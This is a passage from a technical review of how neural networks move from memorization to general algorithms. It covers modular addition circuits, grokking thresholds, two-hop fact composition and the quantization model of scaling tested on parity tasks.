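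On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 11 and 1 lies toward 12, and so does the midpoint between 10 and 2. The midpoint between 8 and 4 lies toward 6. All three pairs add up to 12, and their midpoints lie on one line through the center. Each possible answer has its own line, and the network picks the answer whose line is closest to the midpoint, as if the circle were cut into slices.

This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the center of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the sums are different. In the formula for the score, the pizza has an extra factor that becomes zero for opposite numbers:

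$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The pizza method on a single circle is therefore a heuristic. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, and with all six that they identified it got 100%. Combining circles works because numbers that are opposite on one circle are close together on another, so the same method can succeed on one circle where it fails on another.

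Which of the two methods a network used depended on its design. Stronger attention led to clocks, and wider networks needed more of it before clocks became the more common method. Many networks used neither method in a recognizable form. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those methods unexplained.

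McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of the same algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder leaves a group of candidates, and only one number is in both groups. In the networks, each frequency also picks out a group of candidates, but the group has no sharp boundary. For 100 + 50, frequency 14 leaves 37, 29 and 21 as candidates. Frequency 35 then rules out 29, and frequency 52 counts against 21.

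McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, for both prime and composite moduli. Whether the networks learned one algorithm or several depends on how detailed the description is. The clock and pizza algorithms compute different intermediate values and have different weaknesses, but both narrow down the answer by combining groups.

Like the last-digit and size rules for ordinary addition, the parts of this general algorithm are joined by AND, but the algorithm grows much more slowly. The number of frequencies the networks learned rose only with the logarithm of the modulus, as McCracken and colleagues' theory predicted.

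### Why larger networks memorize first

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, asked how the sequence changes with network size. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths, mainly on modular division, using half of the table as training data and ten random starts for each combination of width and modulus.

They first measured how much the networks could memorize by training them on random answers, which contain no pattern. Storage capacity grew by about 0.785 bits per parameter. A network might be expected to start memorizing as soon as its capacity exceeds the information in the training answers. For a modulus of 113, this size is easy to work out:

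- Division by zero is impossible, so the table has 113 × 112 = 12,656 entries, and half of them make 6,328 training examples.
- The network chooses each answer from 115 symbols (113 numbers and two signs), so a random answer carries $\log_2 115 \approx 6.85$ bits.
- The whole set carries about 43,300 bits, and storing them takes 43,300 / 0.785 ≈ 55,000 parameters.

Song and Ye found, however, that networks well above this kind of threshold could still generalize without memorizing first. Having room to memorize wasn't enough, because memorizing also takes time. Across all the sizes they tested, the number of epochs needed to memorize random answers depended mainly on $f$, the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

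$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\, e^{11.11 f}$$

They fitted this formula for values of $f$ between about 0.02 and 0.51. For a modulus of 113, it gives:

| Parameters | Share of capacity filled ($f$) | Epochs to memorize |
|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 0.50 | 3,100 |
| 220,000 | 0.25 | 190 |
| 550,000 | 0.10 | 37 |
| 1,100,000 | 0.05 | 21 |

Doubling the number of parameters from 110,000 to 220,000 cuts the time a network takes to memorize by a factor of 16. Larger networks also generalize faster, but the gain is smaller, with each doubling cutting the time to generalize by slightly more than half.

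The result is three regimes. The smallest networks learn neither the training examples nor the rule within the time allowed. Medium-sized networks find the general solution before they could have memorized the data, so they generalize immediately. Large networks memorize first and generalize later, which is called grokking. The delay appears because large networks memorize so quickly, not because they take longer to find the general solution.

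Across ten moduli, the size at which grokking began closely followed the size at which the two times were equal, but was typically about 32% smaller. This gap changed with the training settings, so the method must be recalibrated for each setting. Song and Ye also counted any delay as grokking, even a single epoch. For a modulus of 113, networks with about 138,000 parameters memorized first in all ten runs, but in at least one run the delay was only two epochs, whereas Power and colleagues reported a thousandfold delay. The result concerns which solution comes first, and most of the delays near the boundary would be easy to miss.

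### When there is no delay

A network that shows no grokking may have generalized immediately. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments with modulus 113, networks trained on 30–50% of the sums grokked, and those trained on 60% or more generalized right away. With modulus 401, networks generalized right away when trained on only 20% of the sums, because the table is much larger. Song and Ye's formulas predicted that above a modulus of about 168, there would be no network size at which every run memorized first. They found a few exceptions up to 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. Grokking returned at 197 when they reduced the share of sums used for training.

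The absence of grokking can also mean that a network is still memorizing. Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 10% or 20% of the sums for modulus 113 and saw no generalization in 40,000 epochs. Varma and colleagues trained for millions of epochs on 12–16% of the sums, and many of their networks eventually generalized. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure accuracy on unseen sums and, when it is low, keep training for much longer.

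Grokking depends as much on whether the training data repeats as on how much there is. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on ordinary five-digit addition with new random sums at every step, its training and test losses fell together. When they trained it repeatedly on the same 700 sums, it grokked. *Omnigrok* (2022) also produced grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and required a somewhat unusual setup, which Varma and colleagues describe as starting from very large weights.

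Ordinary pretraining lacks most of these conditions. A language model trains mainly on new text, so it can't reach near-zero loss by memorizing a small set and then spend thousands of epochs on the same examples. Developers commonly use weight decay in pretraining, but usually at about a tenth of the strength in Nanda and colleagues' main experiment. In that experiment, weight decay had its effect during a long period of near-perfect training accuracy, which pretraining lacks. Researchers have looked for similar switches in tasks that require chaining facts and in pretraining itself, and have found angle-like codes for numbers in language models. But we can't tell from a smooth pretraining curve whether a model has learned a general algorithm. It could have learned one early, without a visible delay, or it could still be relying on heuristics.

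## Chained facts and sentence pairs: whether the switch occurs outside toy arithmetic

A network that learns a rule for modular addition can discard its memorized answers, but no rule can supply someone's birth date. For questions about the world, the closest thing to a general algorithm is a procedure for combining stored facts. Researchers have trained networks on invented facts to test whether they switch to such a procedure, and have looked for similar switches in language models.

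### A circuit for two-step questions

A network can answer "When was Barack's wife born?" without writing out any steps by first looking up Barack's wife, Michelle, and then her birth year, 1964. Researchers call each lookup a hop. Michelle is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but doesn't appear in the question.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. The training data included every fact on its own, but its two-hop questions used only 95% of the facts, with the other 5% held out.

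One network answered over 99% of its training examples correctly after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, its accuracy on new two-hop questions had not exceeded 9.2%, even when both facts came from the 95% that were not held out. It needed about 50 times as many steps to approach 100% on those questions. On questions that combined two held-out facts, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

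Patching experiments showed that the late improvement came from a circuit in which the lower five layers look up the first fact and store the bridge entity, and the upper layers use it to look up the second. Before grokking, the bridge entity was already present, but changing it had little effect on the answer. The network had probably memorized a separate answer for each combination, such as "Barack, wife, born". The network's growing dependence on the bridge entity suggests a switch like the one in modular addition.

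The two-hop circuit also has to store less. A network that memorizes everything stores 273,600 two-hop training questions and 40,000 single facts, or 313,600 items in total. The circuit stores at most 80,000, because it needs no more than one copy of each fact in the lower layers and one in the upper layers. Its advantage grows with the number of two-hop questions per fact. When Wang and colleagues raised that number from 7.2 to 18, a network got 96.7% of new questions right before it had finished fitting its training set. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed didn't shorten the delay before generalization relative to the time needed to fit the training data.

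### Why held-out facts fail

The circuit works for new pairs of facts, but it relies on a second table of facts in the upper layers. Nothing in training pushes the network to store a fact there if that fact never serves as a second hop.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the first and second hops separately. After long training, their networks could use a held-out fact in the first hop but never in the second. The networks also failed when the second hop of a test question needed a fact that training questions had used only as a first hop.

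Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern and looked at what the upper layers learn from single facts. When a network answers "When was Michelle born?", the lower layers already retrieve 1964, and the upper layers only pass it on. Training on single facts therefore doesn't teach the upper layers to look up Michelle's birth year from an internal representation of her.

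One remedy is to run the same block of layers twice, so that both hops can use the same stored facts. Zhang and colleagues trained such a parameter-sharing transformer on invented facts and another on sentences based on the database Wikidata:

| Facts in the question | Standard network, invented facts | Shared layers, invented facts | Shared layers, Wikidata text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither held out | 100% | 100% | 100% |
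| First held out | Partial success | 97% | 98% |
| Second held out | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Both held out | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) found in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* that networks with shared layers improve in stages. The networks first memorize the training questions, then answer new combinations of facts already used in two-hop questions, and only much later learn to combine facts held out of those questions.

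Standard transformers can do it too if the training data change. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, used a smaller set of facts and showed the network each fact a second time, with a meaningless placeholder that moved it to the position of a second hop. They added no two-hop questions about held-out facts, yet the network eventually answered all such questions correctly. It failed when only the held-out facts appeared in the new format. The network seems to connect the new format to the two-hop circuit only if facts it already knows how to combine also appear in that format.

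A task that doesn't require sequential lookups avoids the problem. Wang and colleagues also trained transformers to compare two entities, for instance by age. The lower layers can look up both ages at once, so one copy of each fact is enough. After grokking, these networks handled held-out facts without shared layers.

### Extending a path that already exists

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, asked whether grokking gives a network a new way to reason. They used a parameter-sharing transformer and the same design as Wang and colleagues, with 2,000 entities, 40,000 facts and 5% of the facts held out. At successive checkpoints, they tried to read the bridge entity from the middle layers while the network answered questions about held-out facts.

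The network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the correct bridge entity became consistently readable, but the network's answers became reliable only after about a million steps. He and colleagues then trained a second network with extra two-hop questions that used every held-out fact in both positions. Within 300,000 steps, the bridge entity was readable whenever this network answered such a question correctly. So the two networks appeared to follow the same path, although only one had gone through grokking.

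He and colleagues conclude that a network forms a path for answering two-hop questions early in training, using the facts that training questions combine, and that grokking gradually connects the remaining facts to this path. Their conclusion doesn't rule out an earlier switch from memorized answers to the path. The comparison with their second network shows that extra data can replace long training, but it doesn't show that the path was there from the start, because that network had many examples of how to combine the held-out facts.

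In another experiment, the extra questions used held-out facts only as second hops. Accuracy again jumped late in training, but the bridge entity wasn't readable in the middle layers. He et al. call this "fake grokking". But a readable bridge entity is imperfect evidence. Ye et al. could read it in 92% of cases while their standard transformer was still memorizing, long before the network could use it for new questions. A network could also represent the bridge entity in a form that this method misses.

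A test with new facts gives more direct evidence of a difference between the networks. He and colleagues taught them 2,000 new facts, along with 8,000 old ones and the two-hop questions that combined them. Networks with a readable bridge entity could often use a new fact as the first hop immediately, but they failed when it was the second hop, even though they found the right bridge entity. The "fake grokked" network memorized the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones at all.

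He and colleagues restrict their conclusions to parameter-sharing transformers and say that standard ones appear unable to generalize in this way even with long training. Venuto and Venuto's later result shows that their ability to do so depends on how the training data present the facts. But it doesn't show that standard transformers would develop in the same way in He and colleagues' other experiments.

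High accuracy on held-out facts can also come from a shortcut. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that a small change to the training data let networks solve two-hop questions about held-out facts, but that they tended to connect the subject directly to the answer.

### From invented facts to language models

Similar failures occur in ordinary language. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group, the pretraining text also included two-hop statements, such as when a person's friend was born. After fine-tuning, the best model correctly answered 78% of new two-hop questions about this group. For the other people, accuracy never exceeded 2%. When the pretraining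 text had no two-hop statements, increasing the model from 124 million to 774 million parameters didn't help. Karmim and colleagues suspect that their models learned associations about particular people instead of a reusable way to combine facts.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a similar limit in larger models. After fine-tuning on invented facts, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o couldn't combine two of them without writing out the steps, but they could sometimes combine one with a fact they had learned in pretraining.

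Newer models do better on real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Without written steps, GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, got 60% when the question was followed by a meaningless count from 1 to 300, and 46% without the count.

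These scores don't show whether newer models have a more general circuit. The models differ in training as well as size, and pretraining text may already use many real facts as second hops. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also says it is still unclear whether language models look up one fact after another or represent the combined relation directly.

### Signs of grokking during pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalization in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters that saw most of its pretraining text only once. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token.

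Li and colleagues compared ten checkpoints on mathematics, code, common sense and scientific text. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmark questions. They grouped texts and questions by when the model mastered them and matched groups with similar content. In the matched mathematics groups, benchmark accuracy rose after the training loss had leveled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model learned later.

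They also tracked which experts each text used in successive layers, and measured how many edits separated one text's list from another's. For example, the lists 3, 7, 2 and 3, 7, 4 are one edit apart. After the model had memorized a group of texts, the average distance between their lists fell. Across the four subjects, the correlation between this distance and benchmark accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98. Li and colleagues infer that the model kept learning structure that different texts could share, and moved from memorization to generalization.

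This is weak evidence for a change of mechanism. A low loss on a text doesn't show that the model memorized it, since a model that generalizes well can predict text it hasn't seen. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss may level off before the model reaches some of its training data. The delay is also measured between two different tasks, and answering benchmark questions may be harder than predicting related text. The correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. The same experts could also perform different computations on two texts. To show that shared routes cause the improvement, researchers would have to change the routes and measure the effect.

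*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) avoids comparing different tasks. It followed models with 35 million to 130 million parameters on five grammatical patterns. The examples were split into a stand-in training set and a stand-in test set based on the models' exposure to training text. Accuracy became high on the stand-in training set first. This is better evidence of a delay, but it doesn't show that a general circuit replaced an earlier one.

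### General behavior built on heuristics

An earlier study of sentence pairs found that a model learned to generalize late in training, but without replacing its heuristics. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A simple heuristic is to answer yes if the sentences share most of their words. This often works, but it fails on "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs leveled off early, while its accuracy on such misleading pairs began to rise much later.

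If a separate general circuit had replaced the heuristic, the two should occupy distinct subnetworks, and the model should need fewer parts after the switch. To test this, Bhaskar and colleagues repeatedly searched for small sets of attention heads and feed-forward blocks that could reproduce the model's answers on ordinary pairs with everything else ablated. The same nine attention heads appeared in every set, including sets that failed on nearly all misleading pairs. These nine were already present just before accuracy on misleading pairs began to rise, and four of them mainly linked repeated words. As the model improved on misleading pairs, more parts were needed to match its performance.

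Ablation showed that the later behavior depended on the early heads:

| Heads removed | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with subject and object swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| One of the nine | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| Three of the nine | 80.4% | 3.6% |

The one head in the second row had the largest effect of the nine when removed alone. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT learned to generalize by adding heads that use the output of the heuristic ones. Noticing that two sentences share words helps in checking whether those words have changed roles.

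The full model was still far from a general algorithm. It correctly judged only 33% of misleading pairs with an "if" clause, such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Some smaller subnetworks did better on swapped words and others on clauses, which suggests that many of the added parts were narrow too. This report would class adding such parts as accumulation, except that the old parts took on a new use. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2 but warned that models with 7 billion or more parameters might generalize differently.

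### Three routes to generalization

Replacement is therefore only one of at least three ways a network can come to handle new inputs. It can also connect more facts to an existing path, or build new parts on top of its heuristics. Ablating the older mechanism after generalization should help distinguish them:

| Route | Example | Expected effect of ablating the older mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Modular addition | New inputs are unaffected or improve |
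| Extension of a path | Held-out facts in two-hop questions | Both old and newly connected facts fail |
| Building on heuristics | Sentence pairs | The more general behavior fails |

The networks with shared layers appear to change in two stages, first replacing memorized answers with a two-hop circuit and then extending that circuit to held-out facts.

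## Many parity tasks: skills learned in order of frequency

A network trained only on modular addition has one skill to learn, whereas a language model has to learn many, most of them rarely needed. According to the quantization hypothesis, larger models do better because they have learned more of the rare skills. In this account models improve by accumulating skills, and the hypothesis is precise enough to predict the shape of a scaling law.

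### From separate skills to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, wanted to explain why average loss falls smoothly as models grow while some single abilities appear abruptly. They proposed three hypotheses:

1. What a network has to learn breaks down into separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and its performance depends only on which ones it has learned.
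2. Some quanta lower the loss more than others, so a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. A larger network gets further down the same list.
3. The frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law.

If we number the quanta from most to least used, the third hypothesis says that the share of predictions that use quantum $k$ is

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

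for some positive constant $\alpha$. To keep the sums simple, Michaud and colleagues assume that each prediction depends on one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on those predictions from $b$ to $a$. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has loss $a$ on the predictions they cover and $b$ on all the others. Its excess loss, the part above $a$, is

$$L_n - a = (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

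The last step replaces the sum with an integral, since the area under $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ beyond $n$ is $n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$.

The scaling law depends on the number of quanta $n$ that a network can learn. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the network's parameter count $N$, so the excess loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a quantum only if the training set contains at least $\tau$ examples that use it. A set of $D$ examples contains about $Dp_k$ that use quantum $k$, so the last quantum learned satisfies $Dp_n = \tau$. This makes $n$ proportional to $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ and the excess loss proportional to $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

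With $\alpha = 0.4$, the value in their main experiment, the numbers work out as follows:

| Quanta learned | Parameters needed | Data needed | Predictions that use an unlearned quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 unit | 1 unit | 31% |
| 100 | 10 units | 25 units | 13% |
| 1,000 | 100 units | 630 units | 5% |

A network with ten times the parameters can hold ten times as many quanta, which cuts the excess loss to about 40% of its previous value. A network trained on ten times the data learns only about five times as many quanta, which cuts the excess loss to about 52%. Michaud and colleagues compared the predicted relation between the two exponents with measurements from earlier studies but found the measurements too messy to support or contradict it.

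Parameters and data also limit each other. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that repeating the same text doesn't create examples of new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text there is. The separate derivations for parameters and data don't determine a single formula that covers both. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts the parity-task model to explain why architectures that can express more kinds of computation should also scale better.

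### Five hundred parity tasks

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on data they had built to fit it. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if the set contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. If the bits are random, a rule that looks at only some of them predicts their parity no better than chance. For example, if you know two of three bits, the parity of all three is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

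Each input had 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 was on, indicating which of 500 tasks the network had to solve. The other 100 bits were random, and the answer to each task was the parity of three of these bits, fixed for that task. If task 17 uses random bits 4, 31 and 88, and they are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0. Task frequencies followed the power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. In a batch of 20,000 examples, the most common task came up about 6,900 times and the rarest about once.

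The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. Their average loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, data and training steps. On each task, however, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped suddenly, generally earlier for common tasks than for rare ones. The average fell smoothly because it combined many sudden drops at different times. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes the same pattern, in which each parity task has its own transition.

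The exponents matched the predictions less well. The derivation assumes that a task ten times rarer takes ten times as many steps to learn, but in the experiment it took only about 6.5 times as many. As a result, the loss fell faster with training than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. The parameter exponent was somewhat below the prediction when $\alpha$ was small and above it when $\alpha$ was large. Michaud and colleagues suspect that extra parameters make training easier and also make room for more quanta.

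The experiment shows that learning separate skills can produce a smooth scaling law, but not that language is made up of such skills, because the tasks were designed to be separate and all-or-nothing. They also gave the network little to combine into a general algorithm, since knowing which three bits matter in one task doesn't help it find the three that matter in another.

### Tests on language models

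For a more realistic test, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. They measured the loss of models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary) on about 10 million tokens. Across the six smallest models, the average loss followed a power law in the number of parameters with an exponent of about 0.083, so a tenfold increase in parameters reduced the loss by about 17%. They left the largest model, which didn't fit the curve, out of the estimate.

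If predicting a token depends on one quantum, the loss on that token should drop suddenly at some model size. If it depends on many quanta, the loss should fall gradually as larger models learn more of them. Michaud and colleagues call these tokens monogenic and polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or many. They found examples of both, but the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes, which would make them polygenic.

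This test could hardly have failed, because the hypothesis allows sharp curves, smooth curves and everything in between. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation than many hidden jumps. They did only one training run for each model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. Sorting tokens into single-cause and many-cause also assumes that larger models keep what smaller ones learn and add to it. Michaud and colleagues note that scale might instead completely change what networks learn, and their loss measurements don't rule this out.

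They then looked for quanta in a language model. If a model uses the same mechanism for two predictions, improving either one should require similar changes to the same weights. So they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, calculated the gradient for each, and grouped tokens with similar gradients. In many groups, the tokens had something recognizable in common. One group contained tokens that continue a numbered sequence, though the numbers differed.

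The sizes of the groups should also follow a power law. The exponent of 0.083 implies that a log-log plot of group size against rank has a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was about −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of their method at 0.2 or more, so the two slopes agree within that uncertainty. But when they tried the method on a parity network where the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. That error of 0.3 is larger than the gap of 0.16 between the measured and predicted slopes, so the agreement is only weak support. The grouping also covered only one small model, so it doesn't show whether larger models keep the same groups.

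### Skills that build on other skills

In the 2023 model, quanta are independent except for their order on the list. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the model for leaving out how skills depend on one another and combine. These dependencies matter for consolidation because a skill that other skills reuse becomes a shared mechanism.

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on three equally frequent parity tasks, one on bits 1 and 2, one on bits 3 and 4, and one on all four bits. The network began to make progress on the four-bit task right after it had mastered the other two. When Liu and colleagues replaced the four-bit task with one on bits 5 to 8, the network learned it much later, which suggests that the original timing wasn't just due to four-bit parities being harder to learn. They conclude that the network must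 have used the two smaller parities, at least implicitly, to compute the parity of bits 1 to 4.

Whether a network learns a skill at all can also depend on whether it trains on the simpler skills that make it up. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) used four tasks that each required the parity of four bits, and a composite task that required the parity of all 16. When the training data included the four smaller tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, but none of 40 did when trained on the composite task alone. Networks with two hidden layers also learned it faster than networks with one, as we would expect if the first layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them. Michaud et al. call the task fairly contrived and don't know how strong the effect is on real-world tasks.

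In these results, varied training data provides simple tasks that make a harder computation possible to learn. This differs from Hubinger and colleagues' theory, in which variety favors a general procedure because many separate responses would take too many resources.

In another experiment, the 2025 team trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks and tried to remove one family by deleting neurons. Often they couldn't remove it completely without damaging the other, although this varied with the random initialization. A quantum can therefore behave as a unit without having neurons of its own, which makes it hard to count quanta by deleting neurons.

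Even independent skills can affect each other's timing. Liu and colleagues trained a network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, and the network made rapid progress on it only after finishing the common one, a pattern they call a domino effect.

They explain it with a simplified training method that moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. While the network is still learning the common task, that task's larger gradient sets the direction for nearly every parameter. Once the network has learned the common task, that gradient almost disappears. The rare task's gradient then sets the directions, so the network learns the rare task at full speed. Adam, the training method used in the parity experiments, behaves partly like this.

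If skills are learned one at a time and each takes equally long, the time needed to learn $n$ skills grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $n^{\alpha+1}$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, ten times as many training steps would then cut the excess loss to 40% of its earlier value, compared with 52% in the original model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with 500 parity tasks, the best-performing settings mostly gave exponents between the two predictions. The order in which skills are learned still depends on their frequency, but the time a rare skill takes also depends on the training method.

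### Frequency divided by difficulty

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine frequency and dependence in one formula. They give each unlearned quantum $q$ a priority

$$\omega_q = \frac{p_q}{\kappa_q}$$

where the demand $p_q$ is the share of examples that need the quantum, and the conditional complexity $\kappa_q$ measures how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. The quantum with the highest priority comes next. Their example of conditional complexity is the function $x^8$, which is hard to learn directly but easy for a network that can already square numbers, because squaring three times gives the eighth power.

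The formula comes from gradient descent. Examples that require the same quantum the network hasn't learned produce gradients in a common direction, so the combined gradient grows with the number of such examples. How much this gradient helps the network learn the quantum depends on how far the weights have to move and how directly the gradient points there.

Minniti and colleagues tested the role of demand on 64 separate parity tasks. The network generally learned more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In four repeats with new random starts or a new assignment of frequencies, the correlation ranged from −0.63 to −0.77, so frequency explains much of the order but not all of it.

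Other experiments used tasks that a network can partly solve. In one, each answer was the NAND of two parts, which is 0 if both parts are 1 and otherwise 1. One part was a single bit, and the other was the parity of three bits, which several tasks shared. If a network has learned only the single bit, it can answer correctly when that bit is 0, because the answer must be 1. When the bit is 1, the answer depends on the parity, so the network has to guess. Its average loss is therefore half a bit, compared with about 0.81 bits for a network that has learned neither part.

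The loss on one such task paused near half a bit. The network had found the single bit by step 750 but didn't solve the whole task until step 11,400. "If this bit is 0, answer 1" is a heuristic, and the complete solution includes it as a special case. Unlike a pure parity, this task lets training reach the full solution through a partial one that already lowers the loss. But the curve comes from a single run, and Minniti and colleagues say it doesn't establish that the network computes the two parts separately.

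### Reuse or shortcuts

A network can learn a composed task by reusing a simpler skill or by learning the whole task as something new. Minniti and colleagues built 48 tasks on two levels to study what determines which of these happens. Each simple task required the parity of two bits. Each composed task required the NAND of a simple task's answer and another two-bit parity. The networks received the bits, a label for the task and the right answer, but nothing that showed which tasks were related.

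The tasks stayed the same throughout, and only their frequencies changed:

| Frequency of a composed task relative to its simple task | Cases in which the network learned the composed task first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

The priority formula explains the switch. A simple task is easier to learn, so the network learns it first when the two tasks are about equally frequent. If we treat the tasks as unrelated, the network learns the composed one first once it is more frequent by a larger factor than it is harder. The table would then imply that most composed tasks were between two and five times as hard to learn as the simple ones.

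A network that learns the simple task first can build on it to learn the composed task. If the network learns the composed task first, it probably does so directly, which Minniti and colleagues call a shortcut. A shortcut can give the right answer to every input, but the network ends up with a separate mechanism for each composed task instead of several that share a part.

The evidence for this interpretation comes from the order of learning and the loss, not from inside the networks. At a ratio of 5, a description that treated each task as separate reproduced the loss with a typical error of 0.070 bits, compared with 0.136 for one in which composed tasks depended on simple ones. At a ratio of 1.1, the two descriptions fitted equally well. So the results support shortcuts at the higher ratio, but they don't prove reuse at the lower one, where the network may just have learned the easier task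 first. Patching the network's internal answer to the simple task could settle this by showing whether its answers to the composed tasks also change.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments with chained facts, more composed questions per fact had the opposite effect and led networks to learn a shared circuit sooner. This is probably because the extra questions were new combinations, and a network would have had to memorize a separate answer for each. Minniti and colleagues instead made the same few composed tasks more common. More composed examples may therefore encourage reuse when they add new combinations, but encourage shortcuts when they repeat the same tasks.

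### A network that names numbers

Minniti and colleagues also studied a task that a short program can solve, turning digits into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They trained a small transformer on 300 numbers and searched its checkpoints for groups of predictions that had improved together, which gave 13 candidate quanta. A model built from these candidates agreed with the transformer on 84.7% of next-word predictions. Candidates that appeared later in training tended to be used in fewer predictions.

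On new examples, the candidates accounted for only 45% to 53% of the variation in how training had helped different predictions. A decomposition of the same size without the all-or-nothing restriction accounted for 75% to 79%. Much of what the network learned therefore doesn't divide neatly into discrete units, even on a task this regular.

The transformer's largest errors were on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002. To see whether it lacked the right structure, the team wrote a program for the task and trained a separate model to follow the program's steps. They used that model's internal values as extra training targets for an ordinary transformer. Accuracy on new numbers with zeros in the middle rose from 61.7% to 89.0%. So the transformer could represent a better procedure, but it hadn't learned one from ordinary training on 300 examples.

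Minniti and colleagues haven't tested their framework on natural language or large language models. They caution that complex skills may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines.

### What else larger models may gain

In the 2023 model, every skill a larger network adds is rarer than those a smaller one already has. In a January 2026 essay, Michaud himself suggested that scale may also add mechanisms that are widely used but hard to learn.

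The priority formula shows how this could happen. Suppose one skill helps with 1% of predictions and has a complexity of 1, while another helps with 20% and has a complexity of 100. Their priorities are 0.01 and 0.002, so the network learns the narrow skill first. If skills learned in the meantime reduce the second skill's complexity to 10, its priority rises to 0.02. So a widely used mechanism can appear late in training, after many narrow ones, and might then take over some of the predictions they handled.

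Loss curves can't easily distinguish this from the original model. A mechanism that helps a little with many predictions would make many tokens improve at once, and so would a series of rare skills if most tokens depend on several of them. Removing the parts of a large model that smaller models lack could tell the two apart. The damage should be limited to a few contexts if large models add only rare skills, and broad if they add widely used mechanisms.

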